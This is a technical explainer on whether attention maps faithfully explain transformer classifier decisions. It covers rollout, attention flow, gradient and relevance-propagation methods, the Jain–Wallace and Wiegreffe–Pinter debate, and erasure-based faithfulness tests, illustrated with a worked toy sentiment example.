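In a model with several layers, the position of "boring" soon also holds information from "not" and other words, but a drawing still shows the attention weight as belonging to "boring" alone.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer classifier to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, given the start of a sentence such as "the key to the cabinets". The right answer depends on "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. The classifier was right 96% of the time, yet its attention weights above layer three were almost uniform in the examples they visualised. They argue that the representations have mixed so much by then that all positions may carry similar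 information. A uniform row in a late layer therefore does not show that every word mattered equally.

Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. Because of the residual connection, each position keeps some of what it had. Rollout represents this by averaging the grid of attention weights with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and then multiplies the grids of all layers, with later layers on the left:

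$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,A_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2\,\hat{A}_1$$

Take two tokens and two layers, with these attention weights:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging each with the identity gives

$$\hat{A}_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

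and the product is

$$\hat{A}_2\hat{A}_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5825&0.4175\\0.32&0.68\end{pmatrix}$$

In the last layer alone, token 2 has a weight of 0.10 in token 1's average. After rollout, token 2's share is about 0.42. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains the matrix products in rollout as sums over paths, and here there are two. On the first path, token 2's content moves to position 1 in the first layer and stays there in the second, which gives 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. On the second path, the content stays at position 2 in the first layer and moves to position 1 in the second, which gives 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375. Nearly all of the influence comes by the first path, which a drawing of the last layer does not show.

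The result depends heavily on the equal split between a token's old representation and the attention output added to it. Multiplying the original grids without the identity would raise token 2's share to 0.77. In a real layer, the attention output may be a much shorter or longer vector than the old representation, and the proportion can differ from token to token, so a fixed half is a rough guess.

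Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest amount that could flow from a position back to each input token. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, the two paths to token 2 carry 0.40 and 0.05, or 0.45 in total, and the paths to token 1 carry 0.65. The results sum to 1.10, so they are not shares of a whole. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that a text ten times as long takes 10,000 times the computation with attention flow, compared with 100 times with rollout.

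Both methods use only attention weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward steps, so a sink keeps more weight than its contribution warrants, and this error carries through the layers. The map is also the same for every class. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's sentences, "the article on … large systems", both methods highlight "article" and "systems", but the map cannot show that "article" supports a singular verb and "systems" a plural one. In generative models, both methods also favour the start of the text unless one corrects for it.

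### Gradients: adding sign and class

To show whether a token raises or lowers a class's logit, a method has to take the logit into account. One way is to use the gradient of the logit with respect to an attention weight, which is how fast the logit changes as the weight increases slightly. In the toy example, this gradient equals the effect at full weight from the table: +6 for "not", −1.5 for "boring" and 0 for [SEP]. Multiplying each gradient by its token's weight gives the contributions, +0.90, −0.30 and 0.

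For deeper models, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, derive the same product as an approximation. If $z_c$ is the logit of class *c* and $A$ the weights of one head, then

$$z_c \approx \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

provided that the logit depends on the weights more or less linearly. The gradient takes in everything between the head and the label, including later feed-forward steps. Its weakness is that it describes tiny changes, and taking a word's weight from 0.20 to zero is not a tiny change in a network that curves.

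Most methods of this family then set the negative terms to zero. A method called Grad-SAM, which Eggen and colleagues build on, does this with the gradients and averages the products over all heads and layers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combine the idea with rollout. For each layer they compute

$$\bar{A}_l = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\left(\nabla A_{l,h} \odot R_{l,h}\right)^{+}$$

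and multiply the results across layers. Here *H* is the number of heads, $\nabla A$ the gradient for the chosen class, *R* a relevance score for each weight, ⊙ multiplication entry by entry, and + the instruction to keep only positive values. The row for [CLS] is the explanation. A later and simpler version by Chefer and colleagues uses the attention weights themselves in place of *R*.

With the negative terms removed, the toy example's map for the positive label would show only "not", at 0.90. This reasonably explains why the review came out positive, but not why the probability is only 65%, because "boring" is missing from the map. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) also object in *AttnLRP* that such maps leave out evidence against the label.

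In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) kept the signs. On a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the signed map for "zebra" was positive on the zebra and could mark the elephant as evidence against the label. Signed maps worked badly on pictures of a single animal. They suggest that with 1,000 classes the other 999 pull in many different directions, and that the map improves if it explains the difference between the label's logit and that of one specific alternative. Such a map shows why the model chose "zebra" over "elephant", which is a narrower question than why it chose "zebra". A classifier with two labels has only one alternative, so signed maps should suit sentiment classification better than image classification with many classes. When Cui and colleagues ignored the signs, the maps could not tell classes apart.

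### Relevance propagation

A relevance method starts with the logit of one class and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until the input tokens have received all of it. For an ordinary layer that multiplies inputs $x_i$ by numbers $W_{ij}$, the usual rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj} + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

Each unit's relevance goes to its inputs in proportion to what they added to it, and a tiny number, ε, prevents division by zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what ε and any constant terms absorb. This property, called conservation, makes the scores easy to read. In the toy example, the scores 0.90, −0.30 and 0 sum to the logit of 0.60.

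Attention complicates the rule because it multiplies the weights by the values, and both depend on the input. Developers have dealt with this in two ways. Some hold the attention weights fixed and send all relevance through the values. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), this group includes a 2022 method by Ali and colleagues and a newer one called DAVE. In the toy example, these methods would return the contributions from the table, with 0 for [SEP].

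AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, instead gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the weights, and passes the second half on through the softmax:

$$R_{s_i} = s_i\Big(R_{\alpha_i} - \alpha_i \sum_k R_{\alpha_k}\Big)$$

where $s_i$ is the scaled dot product from which the softmax computes the weight $\alpha_i$. In the toy, the weights receive 0.45 for "not", −0.15 for "boring" and 0 for [SEP], or 0.30 in all. The score of [SEP] then gets −0.18 times its own value. If that value is positive, [SEP] counts as evidence against the positive label, which agrees with the earlier calculation in which removing it raised the logit. Whether [SEP] should get zero or a negative number depends on the question. With the weights fixed, the method measures what a token passed on. With the softmax included, it also measures how the token changed the weights of others.

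You et al. raise a more basic objection to splitting relevance in half. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the rule assigns them relevances of 6 and 6, and assigns 12 to the 4. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The function is the same, and setting any of the numbers to zero loses the full 24, so the difference comes only from how a programmer grouped the steps. You et al. also doubt the softmax rule, because the softmax still spreads its weight evenly when all the scores are close to zero, and relevance can then go to tokens that gave no evidence. In their tests on BERT, methods that hold attention fixed agreed better with the effect of removing words, although AttnLRP had done better on the kind of test its developers used.

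Researchers have closed other gaps one at a time. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early relevance methods for transformers skipped the feed-forward steps, which AttnLRP includes. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that AttnLRP and its predecessors neglect a token's position, which also affects the result. For vision transformers, *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) objects that several successors to rollout use gradients only to set how much each head counts, when they could also use them to guide how relevance moves between patches.

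Several methods from 2026 are for generative models, whose labels may depend on text they generated earlier. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes three of them. HETA combines attention and value vectors with the effect of masking tokens. FlashTrace follows relevance back through the generated words to the prompt, for a limited number of steps. FlowTracer also uses the network of pipes, but gives more weight to those that lead to the answer. If a prompted classifier reasons before it gives a label, a method that doesn't trace back through that reasoning could attribute the label only to the last sentence the model wrote.

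### One number per token

The methods so far usually give one score per token, but some decisions depend on how tokens combine. Suppose a deeper model learns that "not" reverses "boring", which the toy model could not learn. Let its logit be 0 with neither word, 0 with "not" alone, −1 with "boring" alone and +1 with both. Removing "not" from the full sentence lowers the logit by 2, and removing "boring" lowers it by 1. These drops add up to 3, although the full sentence's logit is only 1. A method with conservation therefore needs a rule for dividing the joint effect between the two words.

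The best-known rule is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a token's effect over every order in which the tokens could be added. It gives "not" +1 and "boring" 0. These values are correct, but a reader who sees "boring" without any colour may think the model ignored it, when the score of +1 depends on both words. Exact Shapley values also require running the model on every combination of tokens. Eggen and colleagues avoid this by computing them from gradient-weighted attention instead of the model's output, and acknowledge that the results are then only as faithful as gradient-weighted attention is.

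## Whether an attention map explains a decision

An attention map ranks or colours the words of a text by attention weight. In the toy example, the map would mislead a reader because "boring" has more weight than "not" but lowers the score. That example is invented, and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how often real classifiers behave this way and what a map must do to count as an explanation.

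Researchers judge explanations by two standards. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the dispute, calls an explanation faithful if it is close to the model's inner workings, and plausible if people find it convincing. A map of "The plot was not boring" that highlights "not" and "boring" equally is plausible, since a reader would use both words. It is unfaithful to the toy model, in which "boring" counts against the label. Suppose another classifier has learned that reviews with semicolons tend to be positive. A map that highlights a semicolon would be faithful but implausible, because most people would take it for a mistake.

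As Serrano and Smith point out in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), an explanation can be faithful even when the model's label is wrong, if it accurately describes what led to the error. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, since the only completely faithful explanation is the model itself, which nobody can read. People can't see what a model relied on, so asking them whether a map looks right tests only its plausibility. Much of the dispute is about how to test its faithfulness.

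### The case against attention

The dispute began with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), by Jain and Wallace. As people now apply their case to BERT and similar classifiers, it has five premises:

1. A sound importance score agrees with other sound scores, such as gradients and the effect of leaving a word out.
2. Attention weights do not agree with those scores.
3. If a very different map would give the same output, the map is not the reason for the output.
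4. Such maps exist for many texts.
5. What holds for the recurrent networks in the original experiments also holds for transformers.

The argument from agreement and the argument from alternative maps are independent, so refuting one does not refute the other. Jain and Wallace drew firm conclusions only about recurrent networks, and their arguments were applied to transformers later.

Their main model was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions. At each word, it produces a list of numbers that summarises what it has read so far. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these lists, and a final layer turns the average into a label. Each text has only one row of attention weights, so there is no need to choose among 144 grids.

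### Agreement with other scores

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other scores. One was the gradient of the output with respect to each word. The other was leave-one-out, in which they deleted each word in turn and measured how much the output changed. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

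τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. At 0.35, about two thirds of the pairs are in the same order in both rankings. In the toy example, [SEP] gets the most attention, followed by "boring" and then "not". Ranking them by the size of their contributions reverses that order, so τ is −1.

The table shows part of the results. Each cell has two averages, one for each class of texts.

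| Texts | Attention and gradients, recurrent network | Attention and gradients, averaging model | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.27, 0.32 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews) | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.34, 0.34 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.75 | 0.06, 0.20 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.36, 0.42 | 0.78, 0.76 | 0.30, 0.43 |
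| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.41, 0.45 |

The averaging model has no recurrent network. Each position holds only a slightly transformed embedding of its own word, and attention averages these embeddings. The model's much higher correlations are partly a result of this design and of how the gradients were computed. A word can affect the output only through its own position, and Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. A word's gradient is therefore its attention weight multiplied by the effect of its position, so the weight contributes to both rankings. In the recurrent network, a word also changes the lists at other positions, so the weight at a position is less closely tied to the word there. The gap between the two models is therefore better evidence about mixing between positions than about the quality of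 attention in the averaging model.

The correlations for the recurrent network are low, but Jain and Wallace admit that the threshold for "too low" is subjective, and that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores can be taken as the truth about a model. Still, they find that these two scores correlate with each other better than attention correlates with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, argue that agreement between explanation methods is not a valid test of them. They compared five newer methods with one another and with attention, on 500 test texts from each of five datasets. The methods included LIME, which deletes words at random and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, and others based on gradients or Shapley values. For the recurrent network, the five methods had an average τ of 0.43 with one another and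 0.18 with attention, a pattern similar to the one Jain and Wallace had found. For DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, the average τ was only 0.11 among the five methods and 0.17 between them and attention, which Neely and colleagues traced back to the input with rollout.

Neely and colleagues reject agreement between methods as a test. They argue that a ranking of words captures only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. Under the agreement test, at most one of the five methods could work on DistilBERT.

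The toy example shows how this can happen. By size of contribution, meaning what each token passed on, "not" ranks first (0.90), then "boring" (0.30), then [SEP] (0). Leave-one-out instead measures how much the logit changes when a token is deleted. If the other tokens' scores stay the same, the change is 0.95 for "not", 0.90 for [SEP] and 0.53 for "boring", because the softmax redistributes the deleted token's weight among the others. Both sets of numbers are exact, but Kendall's τ between them is only 0.33.

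That can't fully explain the disagreement for DistilBERT. Two of the five methods, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, are meant to approximate Shapley values, yet they agreed at only 0.28 across the two models. Some of the disagreement may come from inaccuracy in the methods. Either way, a low correlation with such scores can't show that attention fails as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation experiments as convincing in *Attention is not not Explanation*, the best-known reply to Jain and Wallace, so Neely and colleagues disagree with both sides on this point.

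### Different weights, same output

The argument from alternative maps does not require a second score. Readers can check it by hand on the toy classifier, whose logit depends only on the weights of "not" and "boring".

| Token | Original weight | Alternative weight | Contribution with the alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| "boring" | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 0.15 | 0.10 | +0.60 |
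| the other four together | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Logit | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.60 |

The label and the 65% probability stay the same. If all of the 0.80 went to "plot", a coloured map would shade "plot" darkest, "not" faintly and "boring" not at all. A reader of that map would explain the decision very differently.

There are infinitely many such alternatives. Any weights will do that satisfy

$$6\,\alpha_{\text{not}} - 1.5\,\alpha_{\text{boring}} = 0.60$$

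and sum to 1. "Boring" can have any weight from 0 to 0.72. "Not" is less free and must have between 0.10 and 0.28. So the output does restrict the map, and no map without "not" could produce this label, but the restriction is invisible to someone who sees only the weights.

Even if different attention weights can produce the same output, the original weights may still be the reason for it. Many combinations of exam results can give the same final mark, but a student's own results are still the reason for theirs. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue similarly that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first false. They also find it unsurprising that alternatives exist when a classifier reduces a review of 179 words to a single number.

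Jain and Wallace can still make a narrower claim. Saying that the model chose "negative" because it attended to "waste" implies that attending elsewhere would have made a difference, and the explanation is wrong if it wouldn't have. In the toy example, this depends on where the weight goes. Moving 0.10 from "not" to "plot" lowers the logit from 0.60 to 0, so the review is no longer classified as positive, while moving any amount from [SEP] to "plot" changes nothing. An alternative constructed to preserve the output therefore doesn't show that the output doesn't depend on attention in general. Showing that requires changing the weights without aiming for any particular result.

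Bibal and colleagues describe a more radical objection by Christopher Grimsley and colleagues, who hold that attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate their link to the output from the rest of the model. If they are right, the question that the experiments on both sides were meant to settle has no answer. But in the toy example we can say exactly what happens if the weight of "not" falls by 0.10, although it is difficult to say which such changes matter.

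### Looking for alternative maps in real classifiers

In one experiment, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was small for many texts, even where one word had held most of the weight. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They often found weights that hardly overlapped with the originals. For one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but both gave an output of 0.01. Random shuffling typically changed that output by only 0.006.

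The diabetes summaries were an exception. When the model classified a patient as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those summaries are near-certain signs of the disease, and that the prediction depends heavily on them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that these alternative weights don't belong to any model. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a real model computes them from parameters that it applies to every text. To give "plot" most of the weight in the toy, a developer would have to change the query of [CLS] or the keys, which would change the weights in every other review. (The softmax also can't produce a weight of exactly 0, only approach it.) A fair test would be to try to train a whole model that makes the same predictions with different maps.

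They trained such models. For each text, the new model *a* had to match the output of the original model *b* while moving its attention weights away:

$$\text{loss} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

With two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) is the difference in the predicted probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how different the two sets of weights are, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

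On IMDb, one new model performed about as well as the original with very different attention weights. It scored 0.905 on F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, and the original scored 0.902. Their predicted probabilities differed by 0.022 on average. Their weights differed by 0.615, on a scale where 0 means identical weights and 0.69 means no overlap. On diabetes, the same setting lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that attention is easy to manipulate on most of the datasets, although less so than the text-by-text search had suggested.

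They ran two more tests. In one, they forced the recurrent network to give every position the same weight, to see whether it needed attention. In the other, they used attention weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights point to informative words, the simpler model should perform well with them.

| Texts | Recurrent network, learned weights | Recurrent network, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, learned weights | Simple model, alternative weights |
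|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Replacing learned attention with equal weights lowers the score by less than one point on SST and both news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter drop the news datasets because they conclude that these can't settle the dispute, since attention can hardly explain a decision that the model can make without it. One of them, 20 Newsgroups, had the lowest correlations of the text classification datasets in Jain and Wallace's experiments. But the result also supports the critics in one respect, because a developer can draw a convincing map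 for a hockey post without knowing that the model would have done about as well without learned attention.

The guided models are the best evidence for attention. On IMDb, the simple model scored 0.905 with the learned weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, worse than with no guidance, so the learned weights are evidently not arbitrary. On anemia, however, the alternative weights did just as well, at 0.932 against 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter's explanation is that most of the anemia summaries are positive and a handful of words are enough to identify the answer, so the alternative weights couldn't move as far from the learned ones.

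The guided models test whether the weights point to words that are informative about the label, which isn't quite the same as whether the recurrent network relied on those words. The alternative model on IMDb was as accurate as the original, so it must have got the information from somewhere. Perhaps the recurrent network had already carried the content of "waste" over to "was", and attention picked it up there. Those weights would then be useless to the simple model, which sees only the word "was". If so, the alternative model is an accurate classifier with a misleading map, which is what the critics say can happen.

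Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the original network eight times from different random starting points. The maps stayed much the same on SST but varied considerably for texts without diabetes, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising. This variation is a concern for someone who wants to show one of those maps to a patient, because a different random start might have highlighted other words.

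An attention map can be misleading even when nobody intended it to be. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built artificial examples from nine segments, only one of which determined the label, so they knew which segment a correct map should highlight. An attention network weighted the segments and a classifier labelled their average. In two of their cases, ordinary training led to 100% accuracy, but the deciding segment got the largest weight only about 67% of the time.

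In one of these cases, the attention network had learned to give low weight to the deciding segments of one of the three classes. The classifier instead recognised that class by the background that filled the average, as if a map highlighted a patch of blue sky to explain the label "dog". In the other case, the attention network was too simple to tell the deciding segments from the rest, and the classifier compensated. Pandey and colleagues also describe a third situation, in which the classifier can read the label from a nearly even average and becomes accurate while the attention weights are still poor.

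These examples use only two numbers per segment, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. In a real image-captioning system, Pandey and colleagues found that attention overlapped reasonably well with the object the system was naming, scoring 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for 20 random patches. When the map was limited to its 20 strongest patches for a fairer comparison, the overlap was 0.43. This is encouraging, but it mainly shows that the map is plausible, which is not enough to show that it explains the decision.

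Bibal and colleagues report that a developer can also train a model to keep attention off the words its predictions depend on. The attention map then does not show what the model relies on.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Whether any of this applies to BERT depends on why it happens in recurrent networks. Serrano and Smith provide the most useful evidence on the cause. In topic and review classifiers with five or ten classes, they set some weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the label changed. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removing the sentence with the most weight nor removing a random one changed the label in their recurrent models that attend to sentences.

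They then removed items in order of importance until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In the toy example, attention ranks [SEP] first, then "boring", then "not". Removing [SEP] raises the logit to 1.50, and removing "boring" as well raises it to 4.50. The label turns negative only once "not" is also removed. A ranking by gradient starts with "not", so it needs only one removal. Serrano and Smith found the same tendency in every model that mixed information between words before attention. Rankings by gradient beat rankings by attention at least 1.6 times as often as they lost. Ranking by gradient multiplied by attention weight often worked slightly better still.

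Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to overwriting weights also applies to this experiment, but less strongly, because Serrano and Smith treated all the rankings the same way and attention still did worse.

The result depended strongly on how much mixing there was. When each position could take in only its nearest neighbours, far fewer removals were enough. With no mixing at all, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This suggests that attention weights fail as explanations mostly because the position labelled "waste" no longer stands for the word "waste". Bibal and colleagues describe work by Akash Kumar Mohankumar and colleagues and by Martin Tutek and Jan Šnajder, who changed the training of recurrent networks so that positions stayed more distinct or closer to their own words. Both groups report more faithful attention, which fits this explanation.

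Transformers mix information in every layer, so on this account their maps should be no better, and in late layers probably worse. Serrano and Smith are careful not to claim this. They did not test multiple heads or attention in which every token has its own row of weights, and they looked only at the last attention layer.

For a single layer, Lopardo and colleagues have a proof. Their theorem gives the gradient of the logit *z* with respect to the initial representation $x_t$ of a token. With one head, it reads

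$$\nabla_{x_t} z = \alpha_t\left[W_V^\top w + \frac{w\cdot v_t - z}{\sqrt d}\,W_K^\top q\right]$$

where *q* is the query of [CLS], $W_V$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, and *w* holds the numbers of the final layer. The two terms stand for two ways in which a token can affect the score. Changing its representation changes what it passes on, and it also changes how much weight it gets.

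The second effect depends on $w \cdot v_t - z$, the token's effect at full weight minus the current logit. In the toy example, this is +5.4 for "not", −2.1 for "boring" and −0.6 for [SEP]. Removing [SEP] raises the logit because its value is negative.

The attention weight multiplies the whole bracket, so gradients and attention should correlate to some extent in such a model, much as in the averaging model. But the bracket differs from token to token and can point in either direction, so two tokens with the same weight can have very different gradients, and the attention map doesn't show this difference.

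Lopardo and colleagues derive a similar result for LIME, which replaces words with a placeholder. For long texts without repeated words, LIME's score for a token approaches 1.5 times the difference between the token's contribution and that of a placeholder in the same position. Both the gradient and the LIME score therefore include the product of weight and value that makes up a contribution. They conclude that both methods can extract more than the attention weights alone. Their proofs cover only the one-layer classifier.

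Alternative weights also exist in transformers. According to Bibal and colleagues, Gino Brunner and colleagues proved in 2020 that one can split a transformer's attention weights into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't. In BERT-base, for example, a value vector has 64 entries, so other weights must satisfy 64 equations to leave a head's output for a token exactly unchanged, plus one more to sum to 1. A text of more than 65 tokens has more weights than equations, so other solutions always exist. How far these can differ from the original weights depends on the text, and the head may be unable to produce them with any query and keys.

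Lopardo and colleagues also cite studies of trained transformers, to which the objection about overwritten weights doesn't apply. Wen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences of nested brackets and found that they learned very different solutions. In some, a layer's attention pattern was nearly random but accuracy was still high. Yuchen Li and colleagues (2023) found that a transformer can learn the topics of texts almost optimally with uniform attention, because other parts of the model compensate. Both tasks are simpler than classifying reviews.

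Some evidence points the other way. Bibal and colleagues report that Shikhar Vashishth and colleagues (2019) changed the learned attention weights in several kinds of model. Vashishth and colleagues concluded that attention works like a simple gate and explains little in recurrent networks that classify a single text. Changing the weights clearly hurt performance in transformers and in tasks that compare two texts. Neely and colleagues found something similar when they replaced DistilBERT's attention with equal weights. Accuracy fell from 77.9% to 59.9% on one task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. On sentiment, it fell only from 89.0% to 87.9% on IMDb and from 84.2% to 82.3% on SST.

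So transformers depend on attention more than recurrent networks do, at least when they have to relate two texts. This weakens the claim that any attention map would work equally well. But the words with the most weight may still not be the ones that decided the label, because attention can be essential for moving information around even if its weights rank the words badly. Sentiment classifiers such as the toy model depend only modestly on learned attention.

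### What remains of each side

The critics are right that a large attention weight on a word is not enough to show that the word was a reason for the label. Other maps can accompany the same output, sometimes even in trained models, and once the layers have mixed information between words, the weight may not refer to the coloured word. Even Wiegreffe and Pinter write that their results should give pause to anyone looking to attention for the one faithful account of a decision. Recent work takes this as settled. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, treats raw attention in vision transformers as a partial view of how information flows, which may not match how important a region is.

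However, the claim in Jain and Wallace's title is stronger than their evidence. Attention's disagreement with gradients means little when the other methods disagree among themselves, and an alternative map doesn't prove the original one wrong. Learned weights often carry information about which words matter. Eggen and colleagues argue that there is good reason to use attention when explaining a transformer because it is central to how the model works, though they combine it with gradients.

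*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of importance scores, interprets Wiegreffe and Pinter as treating an attention map as one hypothesis about the decision, which still needs testing. Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests are a reasonable start. If a classifier does as well with equal attention weights, or if its maps change with the random start of training, a developer has little reason to show the maps to anyone. If the classifier passes both tests, its maps are worth examining, but neither test can show whether "boring" counted for or against this particular review.

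## Testing attention maps by changing the input

If an attention map shows which words matter to the classifier, removing the darkest words should change the output more than removing the pale ones. Researchers check this with an erasure test, in which they remove or mask the tokens ranked highest on the map, run the classifier again and compare the outputs. The test leaves the trained model unchanged, so it avoids the objection to overwriting attention weights by hand.

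### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

The two most common scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of the predicted label for text *x*, and let *r* be the words that the map ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

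Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the words in *r* are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. Good scores are high for comprehensiveness and low for sufficiency. Sufficiency is negative if the classifier is more confident with *r* alone than with the whole text. DeYoung and colleagues proposed both as simple first measures and said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question.

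Both scores depend on how many words *r* contains, so researchers usually average over several sizes. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Papers also use the same name for different formulas. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the drop in probability by the original probability, so a fall from 65% to 41% scores 0.36, while the *ERASER* formula gives 0.23.

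Deletion and insertion curves cover every size of *r*, and are most common for images. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, summarise each curve by the area under it:

$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 p(x \setminus r_f)\,df, \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 p(r_f)\,df$$

Here $r_f$ is the top-ranked fraction *f* of the pixels. If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly during deletion, giving a small area, and recovers quickly during insertion, giving a large one.

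### Deleting one token from the toy example

Suppose someone deletes "not" from "The plot was not boring" and nothing else about the toy classifier changes. The remaining weights sum to 0.85, so the softmax divides each of them by 0.85. The weight of "boring" rises from 0.20 to about 0.235, and its contribution becomes −0.35, which is the whole logit. The same calculation works for deleting the other tokens. The last column shows the result of replacing the token instead with a placeholder that keeps its weight but contributes nothing to the logit.

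| Token removed | Contribution in the full text | Logit after deletion | Positive probability after deletion | Positive probability with a placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 0.60 | 65% | 65% |
| "not" | +0.90 | −0.35 | 41% | 43% |
| "boring" | −0.30 | 1.13 | 75% | 71% |
| [SEP] | 0 | 1.50 | 82% | 65% |

Deleting "not" flips the label, and deleting "boring" makes the classifier more confident, as their contributions would suggest. Deleting [SEP], which contributed nothing, raises the probability even more, because the other tokens take over its weight. Replacing [SEP] with a placeholder has no effect. Whether a map should mark [SEP] as important therefore depends on how the tester removes it.

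Which tokens rank as important also depends on the scoring rule. Counting label flips identifies only "not" as important, while measuring the size of any change ranks [SEP] second. Comprehensiveness counts only drops, so a map that ranks [SEP] first gets the worst score of the three, −0.17.

Most testers leave the special tokens in place, and the two scores then agree better. When [SEP] is left out of the attention map, "boring" ranks first. Removing "boring" gives a comprehensiveness of −0.11. Keeping only "boring" and the special tokens gives a positive probability of about 41%, so sufficiency is 0.24. For "not", comprehensiveness is 0.23 and sufficiency is −0.12, so both scores correctly rank "not" above "boring".

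Even so, an accurate map can receive a lower score. Suppose a map ranks words by the size of their contribution, regardless of sign, so that "not" comes first and "boring" second. Removing both gives a logit of 0 and a probability of 50%, and comprehensiveness falls from 0.23 to 0.15. "Boring" does matter to the prediction, as the map shows, but it counted against the label, so removing it reverses part of the drop.

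### Texts with holes

The toy sentence is still ordinary English without "not", but a film review missing half its words is probably unlike anything the classifier saw in training. As *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) points out, the model may behave differently because the text is unfamiliar, whether or not the missing words were important. The problem grows as more words are removed, and *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) argues that past a certain point on a deletion curve, the model's probabilities are no longer reliable.

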